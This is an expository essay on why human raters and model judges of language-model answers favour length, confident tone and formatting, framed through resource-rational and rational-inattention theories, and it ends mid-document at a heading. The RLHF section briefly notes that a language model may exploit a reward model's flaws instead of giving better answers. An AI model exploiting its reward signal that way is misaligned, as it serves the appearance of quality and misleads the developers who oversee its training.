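# Resource-Rational Models of How Evaluators Simplify What They Grade

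## How language model answers are graded and where the grades go wrong

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the companies that build them need to tell good answers from bad ones. A computer can check the answer to a question with a definite result, such as a sum. For most other questions, a person or another model has to grade the answers. These graders seldom check everything in an answer, and they rely on features that are quick to notice, such as how long the answer is, how sure it sounds and how neat it looks. Resource-rational models, a family of theories from cognitive science, explain such habits as the best use of limited time and attention. Whether this explanation fits the grading of language model answers matters in practice as well as in theory, because developers train new models on the grades.

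### Who does the grading

A grader is any person or model that scores or compares answers. Human graders, or raters, are often paid workers who follow long written instructions. A model judge is a language model prompted to do the same job. Its prompt contains instructions, the user's question and usually two candidate answers, and the judge writes a verdict. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints an influential prompt of this sort. Under that prompt, the judge is supposed to consider accuracy, depth and level of detail, among other things, but ignore length. These instructions are hard to reconcile because more detail usually takes more words.

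A reward model also starts as a language model, but developers alter it to output a single number instead of text. They then fit that number to many earlier verdicts from raters or model judges.

Price explains much of the division of labour between human and model judges. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a model judge costs less than a cent. The book's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while model data are consistent but biased. This understates the bias in human data, and the same book warns buyers of such data to look out for verbosity and formatting habits.

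### Comparing and scoring

A grader can score a single answer, say from one to five, or compare two answers to the same question. Developers mostly train on comparisons, partly because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Graders are usually asked which answer is better and by how much, on a scale that may allow a tie (such as one with five points) or may not (such as one with eight). Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and record only which answer the grader chose. This record is called a preference label. Both answers may be wrong, so the label doesn't show that the chosen one is correct.

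Scores and comparisons can disagree even when they come from the same grader. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges. The average scores they gave to paired answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When forced to choose, the models still picked winners, but on many questions with almost no gap in scores, the winner changed between runs. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), by contrast, two-thirds of pairs received identical scores, and direct comparisons recovered differences that the scores had hidden, even when the same judge, GPT-5, did both. A forced choice can thus reveal a real difference or create a false one, and the preference label looks the same in both cases.

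### From preference labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training language models on human preferences, has three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers so that it follows instructions. They then ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict these preference labels. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

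The last step includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that without this penalty the language model may exploit the reward model's flaws instead of giving better answers. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. The best known, direct preference optimisation, still relies on the same assumption about how graders choose.

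That assumption is a formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, numbers that represent how good they are, and logistic(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between zero and one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces such models of choice back to Thurstone's work in psychology in the 1920s and to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, after whom the version for pairs is named. To fit a reward model, developers look for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. For each label, the program computes −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with β set to one, and it adjusts the reward model to reduce the average over all labels. Adding ten to every reward would change nothing, because the calculation uses only the differences between rewards.

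The parameter β measures how closely a grader's choices follow rewards. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes, the grader picks at random when β is zero and always picks the better answer as β approaches infinity. If the rewards of two answers differ by one, the better answer wins 55 per cent of the time when β is 0.2, 73 per cent when it is 1, and 95 per cent when it is 3. Liu and colleagues therefore describe β as a measure of a rater's reliability or expertise.

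Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which is true when graders are merely careless. But it treats every error as random noise. It uses only the two answers' rewards, so for the same gap in quality, it predicts the same error rate whether the worse answer is long and polished or short and plain. For any β above zero, it also predicts that the better answer wins more than half the time, so the better answer will come out ahead once a pair has enough labels.

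Suppose that a hundred raters see the same pair and seventy choose the worse answer. With the true rewards, no positive β can produce that result except by sampling chance. A program fitting rewards to the labels can still match them by giving the worse answer a reward about 0.85 higher than the better one, since the formula then yields 70 per cent. The raters' error is then built into the reward model's measure of quality. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) illustrates the general problem with simulated people who choose by a distorted measure of value. No β above zero makes the formula fit their choices at the true rewards. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object to a fixed β for the same reason and let it vary from one comparison to the next.

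### Two answers to one question

An invented example shows how seventy raters out of a hundred might go wrong. A user asks what year Swiss women gained the vote in federal elections. Answer A is just "1971". Answer B is 250 words long, under a bold heading. It states flatly that Swiss women won the federal vote in the referendum of 1959, followed by tidy, accurate bullet points about the campaign and the cantons that held out longest. Answer A is right. Switzerland did hold a referendum on the question in 1959, but the all-male electorate rejected the proposal.

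A rater who does not know the date would have to do the following to tell the answers apart on their merits.

1. Read both answers. Adults in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* read silently at 252 words a minute, so this takes about one minute.
2. Notice that the two years conflict, and that everything else in B is beside the point. This takes a few seconds, if the rater is paying attention.
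3. Look up the year. Professional annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) needed about three minutes to check one claim, and they had up to ten candidate web pages in front of them already.
4. Check the rest of B, in case its background is wrong as well. If B makes eight other claims, this takes another 24 minutes at the same rate.
5. Decide whether a correct year outweighs a page of accurate background, and record the choice. Allow half a minute.

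Checking takes much longer when web pages are not already supplied. In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), one annotator took more than four hours, or about twelve minutes a sentence, to fully check a document of about 400 words and 20 sentences. Most of that time was spent collecting evidence.

A rater can see that B is longer and neater before reading it, and can notice its confident tone in the first sentence. But the quickest sound verdict takes four to five minutes, and a full check takes at least half an hour. Recorded grading times suggest that raters have time for the short check but hardly for the full one. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to deliberately hard questions. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed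 people who rated pairs of short stories, which have no facts to look up. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Two stories of roughly 500 words each take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so the quickest annotator either reads unusually fast or did not read everything. The researchers kept that annotator's ratings, in part because the pace was steady throughout.

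Three documented biases would all favour answer B. Graders tend to prefer longer texts, and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) attributes this bias to both people and model judges. They tend to prefer assertive language even when the confidence does not reflect correctness, which is how *BiasReducer* (2026) defines the bias. They also tend to prefer answers with headings, bullet points and similar styling, whatever the content. Reward models share such biases, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) points to artefacts in their training data as one likely source.

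### Systematic human error as a research problem

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, seeks to fund research on errors of this kind. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund that began in 2025 and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. One page of the fund's research agenda, AISI's *Cognitive Science*, explains that developers use human judgements as training signals and that people may introduce systematic error into those signals. It lists limited attention among the many possible causes, along with idiosyncratic priors, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots.

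AISI assumes that someone could in theory know the quality of an output, even if nobody can see it at once. It also assumes that the model knows more about the task than the raters and any AI assistants that help them. AISI treats getting good outputs from the model under these conditions as a problem of mechanism design, which means finding rules under which imperfect participants still produce a good result. These assumptions fit the Swiss example well because the year is a matter of fact, but they fit a choice between two poems less well.

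Several of the smaller questions on the page concern how efficiently raters use their effort. AISI asks whether more time for reflection would help or hurt, given that slower raters produce fewer labels, and whether people can learn how much time a choice deserves. In theory, people should make both very easy and very hard choices quickly. AISI also asks whether pooling the judgements of many raters would help. It should if their errors are independent, but if all the raters take the same short cut, pooling will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

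AISI also observes that people can judge whether to trust an expert's message by surface features, such as its tone, confidence or crispness, without being experts themselves. AISI does not list this among the errors, but asks whether similar signals exist for AI models in expert domains. So a confident tone, which misleads a rater about answer B, might also be useful evidence. Whether it is must depend on how often confident answers are right.

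### Quirk, taste or economy

In their workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback signals measure. They note that psychologists have studied heuristics and biases for decades, but that researchers have rarely applied this work to the evaluation of open-ended text. Their question has three possible answers for length, confidence and formatting.

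On the fixed-bias account, these features sway graders in all circumstances, much as an optical illusion persists even when the viewer knows about it. Developers can then apply the same correction everywhere by estimating how much credit graders give for length and subtracting it. On the true-preference account, graders favour the features because they value them. Someone who asks about Swiss suffrage may want the background, and a developer who corrects for length would remove something users like. Nobody wants the wrong year, though, so this account can explain why a grader likes B's manner but not why a grader who knew the date would choose B. If graders instead rely on these features as a sensible way to save effort, the remedy is to change their situation. They should rely on the features less if they are given a reliable page with the date on it or paid for the extra three minutes it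 takes to check. A fixed correction would then be wrong much of the time, because it would be too large where graders had checked and too small where they had not.

More preference labels of the ordinary kind will not settle the matter. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for the natural way of separating quality from presentation. Give each answer a true quality θ and a length x, and let c stand for the grader's taste for length. The probability that A beats B is then

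logistic(θ(A) − θ(B) + c(x(A) − x(B)))

If δ times each answer's length is added to its quality θ, and c is lowered by δ, the two changes cancel and every probability stays the same. A grader who is swayed by length can therefore produce the same records as a grader who sees long answers that really are better. The comparisons determine only the sum θ + cx, which a reward model learns as r. Across 48 sets of verdicts from real model judges, the researchers found that the data carried no information about how the sum divides between θ and cx, and a 26-fold increase in comparisons added none.

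Their proof concerns model judges, but the algebra holds for any grader whose choices follow the formula. To get further, an experimenter needs information from outside the labels. Xu and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted grades, or presenting the same content at two lengths so that length varies while quality stays the same. Neither method would show whether the grader favors length because of a fixed bias or to save effort, since both explanations predict that the longer version wins. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change how much effort it takes the grader to check an answer.

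## A model of what a grader chooses to represent

An experimenter who changes the effort of checking learns little without a theory of how graders should respond. The theory goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, in the 1950s. Simon argued that people settle for an option that is good enough, because they have neither the time nor the computing power to compare all their options and take the best one, as economists usually assumed they did. This idea, called bounded rationality, explains why people fall short of the ideal, but it doesn't predict how far short they will fall in a given situation.

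Later researchers tried to predict this by treating the limits as part of the problem. In an approach they called computational rationality, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) asked which program would do best on a mind with given limits, and expected people to behave as if they were running it. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) used the same name for making the best choice once the effort of thinking is taken into account. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) turned the idea into a procedure, resource-rational analysis. A researcher states the problem that people are solving, lists the strategies open to them and the effort each one takes, works out which best balances results against effort, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

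Calling a strategy resource-rational means only that it gives the best return to the person who puts in the effort. A rater who saves three minutes by trusting a neat layout may be resource-rational, even though the developer who trains on the label bears the consequences.

### Choosing what to leave out

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked how people decide which parts of a problem to represent. Most research on planning has instead asked how people search for a solution to a problem they already have fully in mind. In their example, someone in a living room who plans with only the coffee table in mind may pull it back and stumble over the couch. A construal is the simplified representation a person works with, containing only some elements of the task.

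Let c be a construal, that is, a subset of the elements. The person works out the best plan for the simplified task, π_c, and then carries it out in the real one. The value of representation is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

U(π_c) measures how well the plan does in reality, so leaving out the couch lowers it only if the couch gets in the way. C(c) is the penalty for holding the construal in mind. Ho and colleagues set it to |c|, the number of elements in the construal, so an element is worth including only if it raises U(π_c) by more than one.

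People will not always find the best construal. The model therefore gives each one a probability:

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c)/α)

The parameter α controls how random the choice is. With α at 0.1, the value the researchers fixed in advance, a construal worth 0.1 more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. As α approaches zero, the person becomes certain to pick the best construal. The probability that a person represents a particular element is the sum of P(c) over all the construals that contain it. An experimenter can compare this sum with what people notice.

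### What people notice in a maze

Ho and colleagues tested the model with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Participants moved a blue dot to a goal, around a black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles that changed position from maze to maze. The model deducted one unit for each move and one for each obstacle in the construal. A program planned a route using each possible set of obstacles, then tested the route in the full maze.

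In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes. After each one, they rated on an eight-point scale how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that the model included. The same was true in a second experiment, in which the obstacles vanished after the first move and people had to plan the whole route beforehand.

Such ratings depend on how well people can observe their own minds, so the researchers also tested memory. They designed four mazes in which some obstacles mattered to the plan but lay far from the best route. Participants then saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The model predicted how often they were right and how confident they felt. In another version, participants could see an obstacle only while the mouse pointer was over it. The model predicted which obstacles they uncovered and how long they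 looked at them.

People might also remember an obstacle because they had stared at it or steered around it. The study tested this with two control groups. One looked at the same mazes for as long as the planners had, but treated them as patterns and watched for a red dot. The other followed a trail of crumbs along a planner's route, making the same moves without planning them. The model still helped predict the planners' answers after the analysis accounted for both groups' answers.

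The researchers then compared their model, which they call value-guided construal, with ten other predictors, including two search algorithms and each obstacle's distance from the goal. They removed one predictor at a time and measured how much worse the fit became. On every measure, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit the most or second most. In the first experiment, though, how close people's own route had come to an obstacle mattered about twice as much. These pre-registered tests are good evidence that people leave out what their plan does not need. But the participants were planning routes and were not asked to judge anything.

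### Paying for information by the bit

Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims set out in 2003, puts the price on information instead of on elements. It measures how much a person's choices depend on the facts, using a quantity called mutual information. If someone chooses without regard to the facts, the mutual information is zero. Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, describe the theory as a charge for each bit of it. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how a person who pays such a charge should choose. For a grader with two answers, the result is

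log odds of choosing A = a + (u(A) − u(B))/κ

Here u(A) and u(B) are the payoffs from choosing each answer, κ is the penalty per unit of information, and a is the grader's tendency to choose A regardless of the facts. If the answers look equally promising beforehand, a is zero, as the 2011 version of the paper showed. The formula then reduces to the one developers use to fit reward models, with β equal to 1/κ, so a larger κ makes choices more random. A cue such as length can affect the choice through a. A grader who has found that longer answers are usually better starts out leaning towards the longer one, and gives up that lean only to the extent that learning the facts is worth the penalty.

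*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) applies these ideas to preference labels and distinguishes two reasons why graders may split evenly over a pair. The answers may be close in quality, or the difference between them may be hidden and take effort to find. A reward model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. In the Swiss example, the difference between a right and a wrong year is large but hidden.

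Uneven attention can mislead a reward model even when most graders are right about each pair. In an example by Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C. Sixty per cent of graders prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C because the flaw in C is obvious next to B. A reward model fitted as closely as possible to these labels will rank B above A, because the easy win over C raises B's score too far.

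No set of rewards can reproduce those three percentages exactly. Xing looked for similar inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. Across 15,001 votes, such inconsistencies made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in preferences between models, while chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent. The excess was largest for coding questions, which may be harder to judge. But Xing only analysed existing votes, and uneven attention is just one possible cause. Xing acknowledges that pooling different people and different questions can produce the same pattern.

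In its basic form, rational inattention assumes that a bit of information about length takes as much effort to acquire as a bit about the date of a referendum. This describes grading poorly, because noticing length takes almost no effort. Mu and colleagues show how to assign each source of information its own level of effort, and point out that a used car's price is easier to find out than its condition. With this change, the theory comes close to value-guided construal. The main difference is that rational inattention allows a grader to represent everything imprecisely, whereas a construal either includes an element or leaves it out.

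### Paying a little attention

Another economic theory, from *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Gabaix, 2014), allows partial attention by giving each fact a weight between zero and one. At one, the person takes the fact fully into account; at zero, they replace it with a default, typically the average; and at 0.3, they move three-tenths of the way from the default to the truth. The penalty for attention grows with the weight, and the person chooses the weights with the greatest benefit after subtracting the penalty. Most of these weights may be zero. A rater of this kind who didn't open a reference would assume that it was about as good as references usually are. Ho and colleagues describe their own penalty as a generalisation of this one, but theirs is a fixed amount for each element. Gabaix deliberately avoids fixed penalties, which make people's reactions jump and make the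 best choice very hard to compute, since with n facts there are 2^n combinations to consider.

### A grader with two things to consider

No published study appears to fit a construal model directly to people or programs that grade language model answers. Xing's work comes closest, but it uses rational inattention. The application below is therefore an illustration with invented numbers, and Ho and colleagues did not propose it.

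Suppose that a grader can consider the length of two answers, their correctness, both or neither. A plan is now a rule for picking an answer, such as "take the longer one". U(π_c) is the probability that the rule picks the better answer, multiplied by v, the value of a correct grade to the grader, which may include pay, professional pride and the fear of an audit. Choosing by length picks the better answer 60 per cent of the time, and considering length carries an attention penalty of 0.02. Choosing by correctness picks it 90 per cent of the time, with a penalty of 0.40.

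| What the grader considers | Picks the better answer | Cost | Value at v = 1 | Value at v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Length | 60% | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| Correctness | 90% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Both | 91% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 1.40 |

Using length only slightly improves the accuracy of a grader who checks. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, checking gives the right verdict in 85, the wrong one in five, and no verdict in ten. Guessing in those ten would add five correct grades on average, while going by length would add six.

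At v = 1, the best construal contains only length. Checking is much more accurate, but after subtracting its 0.40 penalty, it does no better than guessing. The grader should switch to checking when 0.9v − 0.40 exceeds 0.6v − 0.02, which is true above v ≈ 1.27. With α at 0.1, the switch is gradual. As v rises from 1 to 2, the chance that the construal includes checking rises from about 0.37 to 0.94, and the chance that the grader uses length alone falls from 0.43 to 0.05.

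If a hundred such raters judge the Swiss pair, in which the longer answer is wrong, and their checking mistakes are unrelated to length, about 58 will choose the wrong answer at v = 1 and about 17 at v = 2. At the lower stakes, most raters are wrong even though each follows a sensible policy, because the longer answer is right in only 60 pairs out of 100, and in the other 40 everyone who relies on length is misled.

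The analogy with the mazes is imperfect. In most of the maze experiments, everything was in plain view, so the only effort required was mental. A rater checking a year also has to look it up. The version in which people had to uncover each obstacle with a computer mouse is the closest to grading.

### Five predictions

Each prediction follows from changing one of the numbers. The cost prediction is that graders should rely more on cues when the cost of checking is higher. At v = 1, checking is the best option if its cost is below 0.32. If the rater has a reliable page with the date on it and the cost falls to 0.20, the chance of checking rises from 0.37 to 0.81. If the rater has to hunt for evidence and the cost rises to 0.60, the chance drops to 0.07.

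The stakes prediction is that graders check more when a correct grade is worth more to them, as happens above between v = 1 and v = 2. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, designed an experiment to test the resource-rational theory on moral judgement. They gave 200 people one of two dilemmas at low or high stakes. In one, a doctor faced a queue of patients, and the first in line was never the most seriously ill. Treating people in order is an easy rule, while comparing their needs takes more thought. When all the patients were more seriously ill, the average rating for treating the first in line fell from 5.6 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. Ratings shifted in the same direction, but less, in the other dilemma, which was about painting neighbours' doors for money. Among the language models tested, GPT-4 also shifted its ratings, but the results for two weaker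 models were mixed. The experiment did not measure effort, so people may have thought no harder at high stakes and simply felt that serious illness justifies jumping the queue.

Cue validity is how often a cue points to the better answer in a given set of answers. If the validity of length falls from 60 to 50 per cent, considering length is worth 0.48, less than guessing, and the chance that a rater goes by length alone falls from 0.43 to 0.23. However, this assumes that the rater knows about the change. In the maze model, U(π_c) depends on how a plan works out in reality, but a rater with a new batch of answers can only go by experience. The validity prediction is therefore that reliance on a cue follows its validity in the grader's experience and falls once the grader learns that the cue misleads. A rater who seldom hears whether a verdict was right may trust length long after it has stopped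 being useful.

The substitution prediction is that when an experimenter removes a cue, raters will rely on the next best one. In this example, confident tone picks the better answer 58 per cent of the time, also at a cost of 0.02. If each cue simply favours one answer or the other, adding tone to length gains nothing, because the rater should follow length, the more accurate cue, whenever the two disagree. If the experimenter matches the answers on length, tone alone becomes the best construal at v = 1, with a value of 0.56. The chance of checking hardly changes, rising from 0.37 with length available to 0.40 with tone. If a developer removed length differences from the data to make raters look at substance, the raters would mostly go by tone instead.

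The value of v at which checking overtakes length also depends on the grader's skill. For a rater who knows little history and gets only 70 per cent of checks right, it is 3.8, three times the earlier figure. For a specialist who gets 99 per cent right, checking is already slightly ahead at v = 1. The capacity prediction is that graders with more skill, time or computation rely less on cues. But if a platform allows too little time for any check, raising v from 1 to 2 will not make raters check. An experiment that offers a bonus under a tight deadline could therefore find no effect of stakes even if the theory is right.

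### What a bias or a taste would predict

On the fixed-bias account, none of these changes should alter the effect of length on the log odds of choosing an answer. This is hard to test because errors can fall while the bias stays the same. If extra length always adds 0.4 to the log odds, a rater who sees no difference in quality will choose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time. If a quick check then shows that the shorter answer is better by 2 on the same scale, the rater will choose the longer one only 17 per cent of the time. Without the bias, that figure would be 12 per cent, so length still adds 0.4, but the rater now has evidence to weigh against it. To refute the account, an experimenter has to show that the 0.4 shrinks when checking takes less effort or brings a greater reward. Tone can still sway raters under this account when answers match in length, but only as much as it did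 before.

The true-preference account makes many of the same predictions for a different reason. But someone who likes thorough answers will still like them when checking takes little effort, and even after learning that longer answers are no more accurate. Changing the stakes is a less decisive test, because a rater who earns a bonus for agreeing with an expert may set personal taste aside, so a change in verdicts could mean more checking or just more deference. Experts may also prefer short answers because they need less explanation, which would look like support for the capacity prediction. The clearest tests against this account therefore change the effort of checking or the validity of the cue while keeping the grader's question the same.

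The account also assumes that graders have settled preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that graders often don't, and that they make up many of their answers on the spot from cues in the context. In two datasets, the researchers found that inconsistency between answers was systematic, not random. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This is a strong reason not to treat every label as a settled preference, but it does not refute the account for length, since a person can be unsure about harm and still reliably prefer a thorough answer.

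Learned habits can make a bias hard to tell from an efficient simplification. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025), a study that infers attention from behaviour, adds a term for these habits to the value of each construal. In its example, a driver from North Dakota pays attention to ice on the road by default, while one from southern California may ignore it. A rater could rely on length in the same way, because doing so worked in thousands of earlier pairs. In a short experiment, such a rater would look just like one with a fixed bias. An experiment can distinguish the two only if the new conditions last long enough for the habit to change.

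### The cost of deciding what to ignore

The theory seems to contain a paradox, because a rater can only find out whether an element is worth considering by working out how the task would turn out with it, which means considering it. For example, a rater cannot tell whether looking up the year would change the verdict without looking it up. Finding the best construal could then take more work than doing the whole task. Ho and colleagues asked only whether people end up with good construals. They left open how people find them, and did not claim that people try out every construal as their program did.

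Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, model people as building a construal while they plan, rather than choosing one in advance. People start with almost nothing, imagine taking a step, look at what lies immediately ahead, and add an obstacle only when they are about to run into it. They may later forget obstacles they no longer need. This takes a single imagined run instead of many. In simulated mazes, the method represented fewer objects on average than value-guided construal, and gave the best balance of results and effort under most assumptions about how heavily effort counts.

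The just-in-time model also describes people better than value-guided construal does. On the original maze data, Chen and colleagues found that the two models predicted people's memory about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The just-in-time model was clearly better at predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in two experiments, against 0.65 and 0.74. The researchers then designed a test in which the models made different predictions. Participants predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles that didn't affect which bucket it landed in, and had an even chance of hitting others that affected this a lot. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicted. Their memory correlated negatively with the predictions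 of value-guided construal, at −0.65.

People thus remembered what they came across, even when it didn't matter. If raters work in the same way, someone who reads answer B will take in eight accurate bullet points because they are there, but will notice the conflict over the year only if both dates are in mind at once. However, the just-in-time model doesn't predict that people look further when more is at stake. To make that prediction, and so replace value-guided construal as an account of grading, it needs a rule for when to stop looking, which models of reading can supply. Raters also grade many similar pairs, so they may learn which checks tend to be useful. Chen and colleagues expect people in familiar situations to combine such learned shortcuts with looking ahead.

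What people represent also depends on where things are. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed the maze data and ran a new experiment with eye tracking. People who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, whether or not these mattered to the route. The researchers adjusted the original model by averaging its prediction for each obstacle with those for obstacles within three squares, as if attention were a spotlight. This improved the fit in all three datasets, although people differed widely in how far their attention spread. If attention spreads across a page in the same way, the layout of an answer will affect which of its claims a rater weighs. However, people finished the mazes faster when their awareness departed further from the original model's predictions, which complicates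 any claim that construals are optimal. The researchers suspect that other features of the mazes explain this, such as whether the relevant obstacles were all on one side.

### Whether free costs can fit anything

A sceptic may object that the theory cannot fail, because it can always assume that checking took little effort for raters who checked and too much for those who didn't. The objection has a mathematical basis. Xing proves that for any set of labels and any proposed rewards, some combination of attention and default tendencies reproduces the labels exactly. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, which means log odds of about 0.4. A may be better by 0.4, with raters fully attentive (β = 1), or better by 4, with raters a tenth as attentive, or the answers may be equally good, with raters leaning towards A for some other reason.

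The remedy is to measure the costs separately, fix them, and predict new data. The maze researchers did much of this. Ho and colleagues set the cost at one unit per obstacle and registered their predictions before they collected the data. Chen and colleagues set the parameters of both models on one experiment and kept them for the next, where value-guided construal predicted the opposite of what people did. That failed prediction shows that the theory cannot fit every result.

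Costs are easier to measure in grading than in a maze, because checking takes time that a rater could be paid for. Suppose a rater could otherwise earn 20 dollars an hour. A three-minute check then costs one dollar, and noticing length costs practically nothing. If checking picks the better answer 90 per cent of the time and going by length picks it 60 per cent of the time, the rater should start to check when the bonus for a correct grade reaches about 3.33 dollars. An experimenter can measure both percentages and the checking time in advance, and then vary the bonus. If raters already checked for 30 cents, they might care about being right, and the experimenter could allow for that by measuring how much they check without a bonus. If they still went by length for 30 dollars, despite having plenty of time and knowing how often length misled them, saving effort would not be a credible explanation.

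## What raters read before they choose

A preference label records which answer a rater chose but not what the rater read before choosing. Researchers have begun to track that reading with a mouse, a webcam or a laboratory eye tracker. Three of these studies tracked people judging language model answers. None was designed to test a resource-rational theory, so any support they give it comes from interpreting their results afterwards.

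### Reading through a blur

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the comparison task that produces preference labels. Its dataset, PreferRead, contains 1,000 pairs of answers, each labeled by three people. Raters saw a prompt and two answers in blurred text that became sharp only under the mouse pointer, much as people in one of the maze experiments had to uncover each obstacle. The 300 raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Each received a flat three dollars for a tutorial and ten pairs, so careful reading earned nothing extra.

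The researchers counted a word as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, raters read 55 per cent of the words in the answers. Practised readers pass over many short or predictable words, so this doesn't mean that raters ignored nearly half of each answer. More importantly, raters rarely skipped words near the start of an answer but skipped increasingly many towards the end, especially in the answer they later rejected. They skipped an average of 21.71 words in rejected answers and 15.63 in chosen ones, or about 17 and 11 per cent of an answer of average length. Reading only 55 per cent would leave about 60 words unread in a typical answer, so these lower counts presumably use a looser definition of reading.

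In 54 per cent of trials, raters returned to a prompt or answer they had already left. In 38 per cent they went back to the answer they eventually chose, and in 25 per cent to the one they rejected. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74 per cent returned to their chosen answer last.

Agreement between raters was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is zero when people agree only as often as chance would produce and one when they always agree, was 0.25. With two options that people choose about equally often, this means two raters agreed on roughly five pairs in eight, compared with four if they had guessed.

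The method may exaggerate the skipping it measures, because it makes reading harder. Raters took 315 to 338 milliseconds per word, compared with about 240 for ordinary silent reading. Some people in a pilot study complained that the mouse slowed them down.

### Webcams and a laboratory

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, left the text unblurred. They recorded mouse movements and used a webcam to track gaze direction about ten times a second. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks by 59 paid workers. In each task, a worker picked a topic and put at least three questions to one language model or to two side by side. The worker then scored each answer or chose between the two.

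Here too, people paid most attention to the early part of an answer. They quickly reached the end of short answers and went back over them, but with long answers they lingered near the top and moved down slowly. They read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, and concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer but on a region slightly further into the left-hand one. Some people read steadily to the end, some turned back partway, and some barely read the answer at all. The researchers removed 24 of the original 83 workers after checking how much they had looked at and how well they could summarise the conversation, so the remaining data probably overstate how much some paid raters read.

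Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a worker would prefer. Programs given only the text were right about 55 per cent of the time. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, reached 64 per cent when it was also given the mouse and gaze data. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs on which they tested the forest. Even without that selection, the forest reached 61 per cent, so behaviour added information that the text lacked. One of the clearest signals was how far people read into an answer: the further they read, the more likely they were to prefer it.

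The laboratory study seems to point the other way. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people who read two answers one after the other, rated each, and then chose between them. People spent more time per word on the non-preferred answers and looked at each word more often, although the differences were only about a fifth of a standard deviation. But the "preferred" labels came from other people in an earlier dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how these 24 readers treated the answers they chose themselves. The non-preferred answers were also shorter, and readers may have spent more time on each word for that reason, or because the writing was bad.

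The study helps with interpreting the 55 per cent coverage in PreferRead. The study's participants read answers averaging only 58 words, in a laboratory, and still never looked directly at 51 per cent of the words. Coverage of about half is therefore compatible with ordinary reading, and the gaps near the ends of answers are better evidence than the overall figure that raters stop early.

### When to stop

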